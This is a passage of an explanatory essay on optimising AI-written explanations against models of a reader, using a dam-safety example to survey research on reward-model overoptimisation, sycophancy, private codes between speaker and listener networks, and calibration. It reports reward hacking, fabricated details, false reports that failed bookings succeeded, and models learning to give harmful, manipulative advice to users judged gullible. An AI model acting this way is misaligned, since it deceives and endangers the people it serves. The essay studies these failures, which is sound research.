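This arithmetic doesn't require an exploit to persuade anyone. The empty document with the glossary could be an exploit, and it only baffles people. But exploits that persuade are likely to last longer because, as in imitative generalisation, retraining the reader model on people's reactions to the winning answers removes only the exploits that people reject. After several rounds, the top-scoring answers should mostly exploit errors that people make too.

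Some errors are specific to one model, and these should be easier to find. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to school maths problems. One model, DeBERTa, preferred the correct solution 84% of the time when it was wordy but only about 50% of the time when it was concise. A Llama-based model from AllenAI showed the opposite pattern, preferring the correct solution 56% of the time when it was wordy and 81% when it was concise. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that, as judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured lengthened answers while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter ones. Comparing two such models would expose their disagreement about length, but not a weakness both had learned from the people who supplied their training data.

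Several features of writing can change a reader's belief whether or not the claim is true. One is confidence, because a writer needs no more evidence to write "the dam is safe" than to write "the gauges can't rule out a leak." Another is fluency, because a reader may mistake text that is easy to follow for text they understand. An explanation can also omit the inconclusive gauge readings, or give a precise figure, such as a 0.02% annual risk of failure, that looks like the result of an analysis even if nobody did one.

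A system can add any of these to any claim. An accurate explanation has to fit the gauge readings, which may be complicated and inconclusive. Inaccurate explanations don't have to, so there are far more of them, and a large search has more chances to find one that reads better than an accurate one. Accuracy can still be persuasive, especially to readers who know the subject or check what they read, but the official knows little about the subject and can't check much.

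The evidence suggests that both kinds of error reward style. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models favoured jargon and vague statements more strongly than human judges did. This is a model error because the models overestimate how much people like these features. But *Reward Bias Substitution*, a 2026 paper that reviews earlier findings, reports that agreement with the user's existing beliefs is among the most predictive features of human preference. An accurate reader model would reproduce that preference.

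Large numbers of factual claims also persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the density of fact-checkable claims strongly predicted how persuasive a chatbot was. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the number of claims could account for much of AI's advantage over expert human persuaders, and limiting how much the AI could write reduced its persuasiveness to human levels. The number of claims also predicted which human persuaders did better. Searching for answers with the highest predicted belief change would therefore probably favour those with many claims, whether or not the claims are true.

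### From known answers to open questions

To score well on old dams under an accuracy target, a system has to work out the answer and then get the reader to believe it. The target requires the answer to be correct, but it rewards any way of convincing the reader, which is why the photograph could beat the gauge memo. This does little visible harm on the old dams because the conclusions are correct.

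New dams have no answer key, but by then the system has learned what convinces people and can use that to make its best guess convincing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that its guesses are right for 95% of old dams and 60% of new ones, and that the reader always ends up 95% sure of them. Her confidence is justified for old dams, but for new dams she is 95% sure of answers that are wrong 40% of the time.

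The *Brier score* measures the cost of this. It is the squared distance between a stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better. On new dams it averages

0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.95² ≈ 0.36.

If she had read nothing and stayed at 50%, her score would have been 0.25. The explanations leave her worse informed than no explanation would, even though the system's guesses are better than chance.

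A system could instead learn to make readers only as confident as the evidence warrants. Training would favour this if the system got many of the training questions wrong and the score penalised confident mistakes. But on questions where its guesses are nearly always right, near-certainty is the correct level of confidence, so training on them does not teach the system to make readers less certain.

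The developer may make things worse by continuing to run best-of-n on the new dams. Without an answer key, the developer still has to rank the candidates somehow, and the obvious substitute is how sure the reader model predicts the official will become. That is a movement target, so an answer that convinces her of the wrong thing can rank first.

An altered prompt or a retrained model carries its exploit into every later question, whereas best-of-n selects only a single answer. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system whose prompt was changed automatically. An AI judge had accepted 23.1% of the system's rationales before the change and accepted 80.0% after it. The new prompt copied the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

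### When selection does no harm

Selection does not always cause this failure. Khalaf and colleagues show that, under fairly broad assumptions, as selection gets stronger the true score can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. Which of these happens depends on how the errors relate to the scores.

Weak selection is fairly safe if exploits are rare. In the illustration, a best-of-10 search has only a 2% chance of including one. If exploits made up 1 candidate in 50,000, even a best-of-1,000 search would have only the same chance. However, weak selection can accumulate. A developer might run best-of-10, train the system to reproduce the winners exactly, and then repeat both steps with the new system. A third best-of-10 would then produce the same distribution of answers as a single best-of-1,000 on the original system, although no round used more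 than ten candidates per question.

Small errors also limit the damage. If no error is larger than *b* in either direction, the winner's true score can't be more than 2*b* below the best candidate's, because the model can have overrated the winner by at most *b* and underrated the best by at most *b*. In the illustration, a limit of 0.25 would keep the loss to at most 0.5, but a limit of 10 would allow every exploit. Wahi points out that an error of any size does no harm if it is the same for every candidate, because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

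Selection can remain harmless even when errors have no strict limit, provided very large ones are rare enough. Gui and colleagues prove that when true scores have a limited range and errors are independent of them, normally distributed errors never make more selection harmful. With heavy-tailed errors, where huge values are much more common than under a bell curve, the winner's true score eventually returns to that of a random candidate, because an extremely high score is more likely to reflect a huge error than a good answer. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that if the errors have a thicker tail than the goal, the proxy and the goal can be negatively correlated among the top scores.

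The result of selection also depends on whether the model's errors are independent of answer quality. Gui and colleagues show that even normally distributed errors can make selection worse than a random choice if they vary most for the worst answers. This could easily be true of explanations, since a reader model is trained on sincere attempts to inform people, which include few empty or misleading explanations.

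Gui and colleagues examined real answers scored by existing reward models and found that declines in the true score were rare and occurred only in code generation. This is somewhat reassuring, but each question had a pool of only 32 answers, so most pools would not have contained an exploit that appears once in 500 answers. The true score also measured whether an answer was correct, not what a reader came to believe.

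A developer can also restrict the candidates to statements that the reader can check. This works well for a mathematical proof, because someone who has checked every step has also checked the conclusion. It works less well for the reassuring letter about the dam. The official could confirm everything it says about the dam's age and inspections and still come away with a false belief, because it omits the gauge readings. She would also need the candidates to include the evidence against their conclusions, and she would have to check their statements. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the models that made the most fact-checkable claims also tended to be less accurate.

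## How close is the parallel with reward-model overoptimisation?

The exploit example, in which the true score peaked at around 40 candidates, used invented numbers. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured a similar rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), and much of the later work builds on their experiment. A reward model is a limited kind of reader model, so several of their results carry over to the dam explanations. But the experiment had no human readers, so it measured only model error.

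### A reward model in place of people

Drawing such a curve with people would mean paying them to rate new answers at every stage of the optimisation. To avoid the expense, Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a large reward model and treated its scores as the answers' real quality. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and it labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by marking the one it scored higher. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then optimised answers against each smaller model and recorded how the gold score changed.

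They measured the amount of optimisation by *KL divergence*, which measures how far the optimised distribution of answers has moved from the original one. To calculate it, we divide each answer's probability under the optimised system by its probability under the original, take the logarithm, and average the result over the optimised system's answers. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*.

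Best-of-n has a simple formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

To see why, rank the original system's answers by proxy score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A random answer is equally likely to have any rank *u*, while the winner of n draws has rank *u* with density n*u*ⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is therefore the winners' average of log n + (n − 1) log *u*. For winners, log *u* averages −1/n, which gives the formula. The divergence is 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91 nats when n = 1,000, and only about 10 nats when n = 60,000.

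The formula assumes that the same answer never comes up twice. If answers can repeat, it gives only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. If a system can give only two answers, each half the time, the true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit. Two-page explanations hardly ever repeat word for word, so the formula should be nearly exact for them.

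### The two curves

Gao and colleagues wrote *d* for the square root of the KL divergence and fitted these curves:

best-of-n: R(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: R(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*).

R is the average gold score, scaled so that the original system averages 0 and gold scores have a standard deviation of 1. In the best-of-n curve, α is how steeply the gold score rises at first, and β is how strongly further optimisation lowers it. The experimenters fitted both numbers to their results. The values depend on the method and the size of the reward model, though in reinforcement learning one value of α worked for every size.

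The best-of-n curve peaks at *d* = α/2β, where its slope, α − 2β*d*, is zero and the gold score is α²/4β. One caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/2β as the maximum score. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at *d* = 2.5, which corresponds to 6.25 nats and takes about 1,400 candidates to reach, and the gold score there is 1.25. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1). Its formula can't be right very close to *d* = 0, where the slope is infinite.

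The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing searches of up to 1,000 candidates, and it still held when they tested it on searches of up to 60,000. This makes it more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards. They interpret the coefficients using the four forms of Goodhart's law. On this interpretation, regressional error makes α smaller than the slope of the proxy score, and extremal error is mostly responsible for β.

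Larger reward models led to higher gold scores and a smaller β, so overoptimisation set in later. The size-dependent coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of parameter count. More training data also helped, though the trend was less smooth. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference.

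The size of the system writing the answers mattered less. A system with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because its answers started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This is mildly reassuring about more capable systems, although the experiment compared only two sizes.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare methods. The two methods look much more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score.

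### What later experiments changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that learn from people's choices without a separate reward model. A quadratic in *d*, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well, so the exact formula is probably less important than the rise and fall that both curves show.

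Gao and colleagues had no clean law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and found that the peak gold score grows roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. In their theoretical model, the KL divergence K and the amount of data each limit the possible improvement:

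improvement ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

σ is the standard deviation of the gold scores, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. If p is 1, 1,000 comparisons limit the improvement to 3.9σ and a million limit it to 5.4σ, so a thousand times as much data raises the limit by less than 40%. The square-root law still fitted well when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. For the smallest reward models, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well. Nobody has yet tested the law with human preferences.

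The decline in the gold score now looks less universal than it did in 2022. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small models by reinforcement learning with a penalty on KL divergence. The gold score levelled off instead of falling, but between 41% and 66% of the final gain in proxy score was not matched by a gain in the gold score. The researchers attribute the plateau to the penalty, which fits the 2022 finding that such a penalty works much like stopping training early.

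Other recent experiments still show a fall. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) used rewards based on written marking criteria. On medical questions unlike those in training, the gold score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal reasoning and tested it on 320 held-out questions before and after training. Accuracy fell by 43 percentage points, while the answers looked more expert because they were longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. The paper describes the behaviour as strategic abstention, so the drop need not mean that the model gave more confident false answers.

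### When agreement gets a high score

A gold score combines many qualities, so a fall in it doesn't show that answers have become less truthful. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined truthfulness directly in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. *Sycophancy* here means seeking a user's approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a mistaken belief. They optimised answers against the preference model (another name for a reward model) that Anthropic had used to train its assistant Claude 2. The preference model had learned partly from human choices.

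Best-of-n with up to 32 candidates reduced two forms of sycophancy: changing an answer to suit the user, and repeating the user's mistakes. During reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to repeat the user's mistakes and to give kinder feedback on work the user liked. Best-of-n selected less sycophantic answers when the researchers put a request for truthful answers before the text that the preference model scored.

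A further test used 266 common misconceptions. For each one, the researchers sampled 4,096 answers from a model prompted to be sycophantic and selected the one the preference model ranked highest. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected answers were still sycophantic. A selector that always chose a truthful answer where one existed would have left about 25%. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, the pool contained a truthful answer and the preference model ranked a false one above it.

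Crowd-workers who judged the same material and could not look anything up usually preferred a truthful answer with an explanation to a convincing sycophantic one, but they did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The comparison somewhat favoured the sycophantic answers, because the researchers had selected each one from 4,096 drafts and had not done this for the truthful answers. This bias is realistic, though, because an optimiser that targets approval would also select for convincing answers.

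Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) offer a way to make sense of the mixed results in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They show that the first effect of optimisation depends on whether agreeing answers score higher on average than other answers from the original system. In the simplest case,

change in the share of agreeing answers ≈ λ × a(1 − a) × gap,

where a is the original share of agreeing answers, the gap is their average advantage in proxy score, and λ is a small amount of optimisation. If 40% of answers agree with the user and score 0.5 higher, λ = 0.1 raises the share by 1.2 percentage points. If they score lower, the same optimisation reduces sycophancy.

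The experiments by Wang and colleagues fit this account. Their reward models gave answers about the same score whether or not they followed a user's wrong suggestion, and sycophancy hardly changed in training. But one reward model, which didn't check facts, gave higher scores to invented details than to honest uncertainty. Systems trained against it made up details for 97% to 100% of the nonexistent studies, laws and towns in a test, compared with 83% and 95% before training. Systems trained against another reward model, which also didn't check facts, failed in the opposite way. They left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look the answer up.

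Preference training may not be the main source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models at each stage of training. Before any preference training, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of what it was afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Sharma and colleagues had also observed sycophancy before reinforcement learning began. A developer who finds flattering explanations of the dam therefore can't assume that optimisation against the reader model caused them, and should also measure flattery in the original drafts.

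### What carries over to reader models

A model that predicts the official's beliefs has the same weakness as one that predicts her preferences. It learns from a limited number of responses to ordinary explanations, then scores explanations that an optimiser has picked for being extreme. So the gap between its predictions and her real reactions should widen as the search gets larger. More records of how readers respond should help, but with steeply diminishing returns. Optimising against different reader models should also produce different exploits.

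The 2022 curve also predicts diminishing gains from retraining the reward model. Suppose a developer divides the same total reinforcement learning distance *d* into k equal stages, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is β*d* log k higher than with a single stage. Going from one stage to two adds 0.69β*d*, while going from ten to eleven adds less than 0.1β*d*. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also describes shrinking gains from repeated retraining. For explanations of the dam, these gains would apply only to model error.

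### What the experiment left out

The gold model in the 2022 experiment could be wrong, but the experimenters had defined its scores as correct. One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 candidates was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 30,000 was a sentence about potholes damaging vehicles, which counted as a better answer because its gold score was 0.55.

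Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their experiment is that it doesn't capture cases where labels don't match what people really want, such as when a labeller picks something that only appears to be right. Their example is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. In the dam case, the gold score corresponds to the official's own judgement, so the experiment leaves out errors in that judgement.

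Reader error could make the true score peak much earlier. Suppose the invented best-of-n curve used earlier, with α = 1 and β = 0.2, describes the official's judgement of the explanations, and reader error grows by 0.2 for every nat of KL divergence.

| Candidates | KL divergence (nats) | Official's judgement | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 | 0.46 |
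| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1.25 | 0.07 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 | −0.84 |

The true score peaks at about 12 candidates, and the official's judgement peaks at about 1,400. At that point the explanations inform her no better than an average draft would. Nobody has measured how fast reader error grows, so the real gap between the peaks could be much smaller or larger.

The table also shows why a developer might miss the decline. Gao and colleagues could check the gold score, but a developer with no answer key has to rely on what readers report. An official who believes the reassuring letter will say that it was helpful. Her response is evidence that the reader model predicted her correctly, but she would say the same if the dam were safe. *Better Call Reward* could report a fall in accuracy because its legal questions had known answers.

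People's judgements also change, while a gold model gives the same answer the same score every time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) treats shifts in a rater's state as a separate source of bias in preference data. In a conversation, the system causes some of these shifts. Once the letter has convinced the official that the dam is safe, she may dismiss a gauge memo that would have worried her an hour earlier. The best next message therefore depends on how earlier messages affected her, which a score for single answers can't represent.

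Users can also influence the system. When Sharma and colleagues replied to correct answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. That model is old, but Yang and colleagues found that the finished versions of their three open models still abandoned correct answers at rates of 43% to 68% under increasingly forceful objections. A user who starts out mistaken can push a system into confirming the mistake, become more confident, and push harder.

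The effect of mild selection also accumulates over a conversation, because the KL divergences of successive replies add up. Hackenburg and colleagues chose each reply from at least 12 candidates, which gives a divergence of up to about 1.6 nats per reply. Ten such replies would give up to about 16 nats, the same as a single best-of-n search with 18 million candidates. A small n per reply is therefore weaker protection than it seems, although equal divergence doesn't imply equal harm, given the warning about comparing methods.

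The formulas can't hold indefinitely for beliefs, because both curves eventually fall without limit, while there is a limit to how wrong a person can be. If the true score is an improvement in the Brier score, it must stay between −1 and 1, so the curve has to flatten at some point, which depends on the readers and the question.

### Which predictions to borrow

As with reward models, a developer can reasonably expect the proxy score to overstate the benefit, and to do so more as optimisation increases. The test by Shapira and colleagues is also worth using because it takes little work. Before optimising anything, the developer can check whether misleading drafts get higher average proxy scores than accurate ones on questions with known answers. Higher scores for the misleading drafts are a warning, but finding no such gap is only weak evidence that a large search is safe, since a rare exploit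 hardly changes an average.

The values of α and β, the location of the peak, and the safe number of candidates do not transfer. They vary even between reward models, depending on size and data, and reader error adds a loss that none of the experiments with gold models could detect. Estimating that loss requires questions with known answers and people who have not seen them before. Groups of these people would state their beliefs, read explanations selected with different values of n, and state their beliefs again. Comparing the reader model's predictions with their stated beliefs would show the model error, and comparing those beliefs with the known answers would show the reader error. Also collecting satisfaction ratings would show whether the readers had noticed their errors.

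## What happened when systems were trained against simulated listeners?

Several research groups have carried out parts of that test by training a system to write for a simulated reader. Two of the groups then gave the resulting text to people. The earlier experiments use picture games instead of explanations, because each game takes seconds and has a known right answer. In these papers the writing system is the *speaker* and the reader model is the *listener*.

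### A code that only one listener understood

In *Calibrate your listeners!*, Wang, White and colleagues (2021) gave a speaker three pictures of coloured shapes and marked one as the target. The speaker wrote a message of up to ten tokens (words or fragments of words). The listener saw the same pictures without the mark and gave each one a probability of being the target. If the target was a red circle and another picture showed a red square, "the red circle" was a useful message, but "the red shape" was not because it described both pictures.

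The researchers first trained the listener on ordinary captions of such pictures. They then froze it and trained the speaker to minimise

loss = −log P(target | message),

where P is the listener's probability. A message that makes the listener 95% sure of the right picture has a loss of 0.05, and one that leaves it guessing among the three has a loss of 1.10. This is an accuracy target, because the speaker does well only if the listener ends up with the correct belief.

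In one version the speaker could use only the 15 tokens that occur in the captions. In another it could use the 51,000 tokens of GPT-2, an early language model.

| Tokens available | Training listener, training games | Training listener, new games | New listeners, new games | Share of tokens from the captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 99% | 90% | 80% | 100% |
| 51,000 | 98% | 94% | 36% | 1% |

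Random guessing would succeed 33% of the time, so the messages from the large vocabulary were almost useless to any listener except the one used in training, and they looked like nonsense. The speaker had developed a private code that worked even on pictures it had never described. A developer who tested the dam system on new dams with the same reader model would see the equivalent of the 94% and miss the failure.

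Wang and colleagues traced the problem to the listener's overconfidence. Given a meaningless message, a listener should assign each picture a probability of about one third, but theirs assigned nearly all the probability to one picture. Most of the 51,000 tokens never appeared in a caption, so training had presumably never adjusted the listener's responses to them, and those responses still depended on the random numbers with which the network started. The speaker only had to learn which tokens made the listener choose which picture. The same message didn't help a second listener identify the picture, because that listener had started from different random numbers.

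The measurement of overconfidence has a weakness because the meaningless messages came from a speaker trained against a single listener. Training had already selected them for making such a listener confident. They therefore show how the listener responds to exploits, and it might have been less confident about a random string of tokens.

The researchers then trained a speaker against the average of 30 listeners, each with its own training data and random start. Suppose a nonsense message makes one listener 99% sure of the target while the other 29 stay at one third. The average probability is about 0.36 and the loss is 1.03, hardly better than for a message with no information. With that one listener alone, the loss would be 0.01. Training against all 30 closed the gap between the speaker's success with its training listeners and with new ones. The share of tokens from the captions rose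 from 1% to 48%. Randomly switching off parts of a single listener, which imitates a population using less compute, did not help.

Even so, about half of the tokens came from outside the captions, and the speaker tended to repeat the useful ones. The researchers also measured the distance between the messages and real captions, using a standard numerical representation of word meanings. The 30-listener speaker was closer to the captions than the single-listener speaker when they added up all the words (10.4 against 13.0). When they used only the first word, to allow for the repetition, the two speakers were almost level at 8.5 and 8.7.

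The failure in this experiment was unintelligible text caused entirely by model error, and it resembles the empty document with the glossary. But all the new listeners were networks trained on the same kind of captions, so the success with 30 listeners doesn't show whether a person could follow the messages.

### When the text is still English

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) did include people. Its game uses pairs of clip-art scenes in which two children, Mike and Jenny, camp, wear hats and meet bears. The study started with a captioning model trained on human captions, which described one picture without taking the other into account. On difficult pairs, people who read its captions picked the right scene 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

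The researchers then trained speakers with rewards from a frozen listener. The listener had learned from human captions, which a simple program had selected for distinguishing the two scenes. Training changed the captioning model in some speakers, while others kept it fixed and learned to choose among 20 captions it had written.

| Speaker | Listener's success | People's success |
|---|---|---|
| Captioning model before any reward | 73% | 78% |
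| Reward changes the model, with a KL penalty | 81% | 75% |
| Reward changes the model, which also keeps practising captions | 80% | 68% |
| Reward trains a choice among 20 captions, first method | 93% | 86% |
| Reward trains a choice among 20 captions, second method | 88% | 87% |

Every kind of training raised the simulated listener's success, so a developer without human testers would have seen four improvements. People did better only with the speakers that chose among finished captions. When the reward was used to change the captioning model itself, people did no better than before or clearly worse. With about 400 human judgements per speaker, the fall from 78% to 75% could easily be chance, but the fall to 68% is probably real. For most of the speakers, the listener's results overstated the benefit to people.

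The comparison somewhat favours the speakers that chose among captions, because they could take both scenes into account. The speaker in the second row saw only the target and had to learn indirectly which kinds of caption tend to distinguish scenes. Still, choosing among captions from a model of human writing prevents the worst nonsense, since the model would plausibly produce every candidate.

The gap between the model listener and people was wider when the listener learned alongside the speaker. A pair that started with no English, only 100 meaningless symbols, scored 98% on the difficult scenes, while people who received the same symbols scored 50%. Another speaker started from the captioning model but had no KL penalty to keep it close to that model. It began producing strings such as "it is camping camping", and people scored 62% with its messages.

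Lazaridou and colleagues then ruled out bad English as an explanation by letting a speaker choose only among captions that people had written for the target scene, so every message was fluent and true. When training could change only the choice of caption, the simulated listener succeeded 88% of the time and people 92%. When training could also change how both the speaker and the listener processed the pictures, the listener's success rate rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%.

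In one of these games the message was "Mike has a hat". Mike had a hat in both scenes, so people could only guess, but the listener chose correctly. Training had evidently given the message an extra meaning for the two networks, which the researchers suggest might have been that the hat was yellow, or even something about the brightness of the picture. They call this *pragmatic drift*, a growing difference between what a message conveys to the listener and what it conveys to a person.

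Similarly, in the dam case, an explanation could be true and well written even though the reader model had learned to treat any mention of rainfall in the first line as a sign that the dam is unsafe. Fact-checking and proofreading would find nothing wrong, and the official would learn nothing from that signal. This failure is harder to notice than nonsense, but it is still an error in the reader model, and it leaves people uninformed rather than misled.

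Private conventions like this develop because the listener learns from success in the game, with no person involved. The predictor in Hubinger's market making would instead learn from the official's final answers. That should break such a convention, as long as people keep supplying the answers.

Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, moved the game from pictures to text. Their speaker summarises a passage, and a frozen question-answering model then has to answer a question from the summary alone. The score is

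(1 − λ) × match with the known answer − λ × (summary length ÷ passage length),

where λ sets how much brevity counts. With λ = 0, the summaries grew from about half the length of the passage to more than 70%, as the speaker moved towards copying. With a heavy penalty on length they became telegraphic, because the speaker dropped small grammatical words.

An earlier check in the same paper helps explain the telegram-like summaries. When the researchers deleted all such words from the original passages, the listener's answers became only slightly worse. The listener needed almost no grammar, so the speaker got little extra reward for writing readable sentences. Nobody tested the summaries on people, who may need the grammar more. A speaker trained from scratch produced nonsense, but its reward never rose, so this was a training failure rather than an exploit.

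### A case in which people's forecasts improved

A system can also learn to write paragraphs that leave readers appropriately unsure. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) trained one for people who read about a topic and later have to answer a question on it, such as which classic book has a boy hiding in a ship's apple barrel. The system, based on the small model Llama 2 7B, often can't answer such questions correctly. They wanted readers who came away 70% sure to be right about 70% of the time.

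The training had three steps.

1. The system writes eight paragraphs on a topic. Claude 2 merges them into one and turns the share of drafts that contain a claim into a stated confidence, so that a claim found in nine tenths of the drafts becomes "I am 90% sure". The system learns to write in this way.
2. Claude reads further paragraphs and forecasts the answers to related questions, under instructions to ignore what it already knows. Two smaller models learn to imitate it. One lists the answers that a paragraph mentions, and the other gives each a probability. Together they are the reader model, which Band and colleagues call a surrogate reader.
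3. Reinforcement learning rewards the system with the logarithm of the probability that the reader model gives to the known correct answer.

The logarithm makes false confidence expensive. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the system's guess is right 60% of the time. If its paragraphs leave the reader 95% sure of the guess, the average reward is

0.6 × log 0.95 + 0.4 × log 0.05 ≈ −1.23.

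If they leave her 60% sure, it is

0.6 × log 0.6 + 0.4 × log 0.4 ≈ −0.67.

Any other level of confidence also scores worse than 60%. A scoring method is called a *strictly proper scoring rule* if only the true probability gives the best average score.

Band and colleagues tested the results on people, using 1,008 trivia questions. They measured *calibration error* by grouping forecasts with similar confidence, finding the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size.

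| System | People's accuracy | People's calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for correct answers only | 59.6% | 0.404 |
| Taught to state confidence (step 1) | 57.4% | 0.163 |
| Also trained against the reader model (steps 2 and 3) | 60.1% | 0.116 |

Optimising against a reader model left real people better calibrated and did not make them less accurate. It reduced their calibration error from 0.163 to 0.116. Teaching the system to hedge, before any optimisation against a reader, had already produced a much larger drop, from 0.404 to 0.163. The system in the first row states everything flatly, and readers took its statements as certain, so their calibration error equalled the share of wrong answers, 40.4%.

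The uncertainty ranges for 0.163 and 0.116 overlap slightly, but the same comparison with Claude as the reader, on more than 11,000 questions, gave a similar improvement, from 0.166 to 0.108.

### What protected the readers

Much of the protection came from training on questions with known answers. The system got about 40% of them wrong, so training included enough confident mistakes to make it cautious.

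The reader model's task was also easy. Band and colleagues argue that reading is "not a fundamentally hard task" when a paragraph lists possible answers with percentages, since the model only has to copy out the numbers. Predicting what an official will conclude from two pages about water pressure is much harder, and the model would probably make more errors that an optimiser could exploit.

Even this reader model had an obvious flaw. It gives each answer a probability separately, so the probabilities need not add up to 1. A paragraph that led it to give 90% to each of four answers would receive nearly the maximum reward whichever was correct. To prevent this, the reward includes a penalty of five times the difference between the total and 1. In this example the total is 3.6, so the penalty is 13, while raising the correct answer's probability from 60% to 90% adds only about 0.4 to the reward.

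The researchers also used a KL penalty to limit overoptimisation of the reader model. They added a constant to the reward because they found that this reduced reward hacking, which suggests that reward hacking had occurred in some of their earlier runs. Finally, they took the five training checkpoints that the reader model scored highest and chose among them with Claude as the reader. Because the smaller models had imitated Claude, this could catch errors in the imitation, but not Claude's own errors about people.

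The human test was a good check on whether people extract the same forecasts as the models do, but a poor way to detect reader error. Of 117 crowdworkers, the researchers kept the 15 who did best on two rounds of qualifying questions, and later removed five whose answers no longer agreed well with Claude's. The workers had to read the paragraphs literally, ignore their own knowledge, and mark whether the answer they had found matched the correct one, which they could see. People in these conditions are unlikely to be misled by a confident tone or a friendly letter, and removing workers who disagree with the model makes it look somewhat better at predicting people than it is.

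The improvement carried over only partly to harder subjects. With Claude as the reader, training against the reader model reduced the calibration error on school and introductory college science questions from 0.313 to 0.213. On biomedical questions written by experts, the error fell from 0.389 to 0.342, and the reader's answers were right only 39% of the time. If all of the remaining calibration error was overconfidence, the average confidence was about 73%, the same kind of overclaiming as in the example of old and new dams.

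The system trained to hedge also wrote more vaguely. In biographies, a task it had not practised, 47% of its claims were true, compared with 40% for the system trained only for correct answers. Band and colleagues attribute much of the advantage of this kind of training to less precise claims, which are more often correct. For example, a biography that calls someone an engineer is less likely to be wrong than one that names his employer, but it is also less useful.

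### Simulated users who reward bad advice

The picture games and the trivia questions tied the reward to a right answer. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) rewarded approval instead. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model that had already been through safety training, and had other language models play its users in four kinds of conversation and rate its replies. In each round, they trained the model towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst-rated ones.

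- In *therapy talk*, a user describes a temptation, such as returning to heroin before an important evening at work.
- In *booking assistance*, a user asks for a ticket or a table, but the booking tool returns an error that only the model can see.
- In *action advice*, a user is unsure about doing something harmful, such as skipping medication after an organ transplant.
- In *political questions*, a user's wording reveals an opinion, which may be extreme.

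The original model behaved well almost everywhere, apart from some of the action advice. Within a few rounds of training, it was recommending heroin, telling users that failed bookings had succeeded, playing down the danger of skipping medication, and praising political violence to users who seemed to favour it. The researchers had given it no examples of this behaviour. Its replies varied slightly at random, and those that went a little further in these directions got higher ratings.

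The false bookings are overclaiming, because the model reported a success that hadn't happened. The medication advice is manipulation under the working definition, because it changes a decision by leaving out the reasons against it. In the therapy conversations, users often know that the behaviour is harmful, and the model learned to exploit their wish to hear otherwise.

In most of these experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad replies, which is unrealistic for therapy conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore ran a version in which only 2% of users did. The model also saw notes from earlier conversations that gave clues to the user's character. The model learned to give harmful replies to the 2% and sensible ones to everyone else. In one demonstration, a chef called Mateo describes losing his temper with his staff and his wife. When the notes describe him as independent, the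 model praises him for facing the problem and offers to explore its causes. When they describe him as gullible, it tells him that his staff are weak and that his wife should be more submissive.

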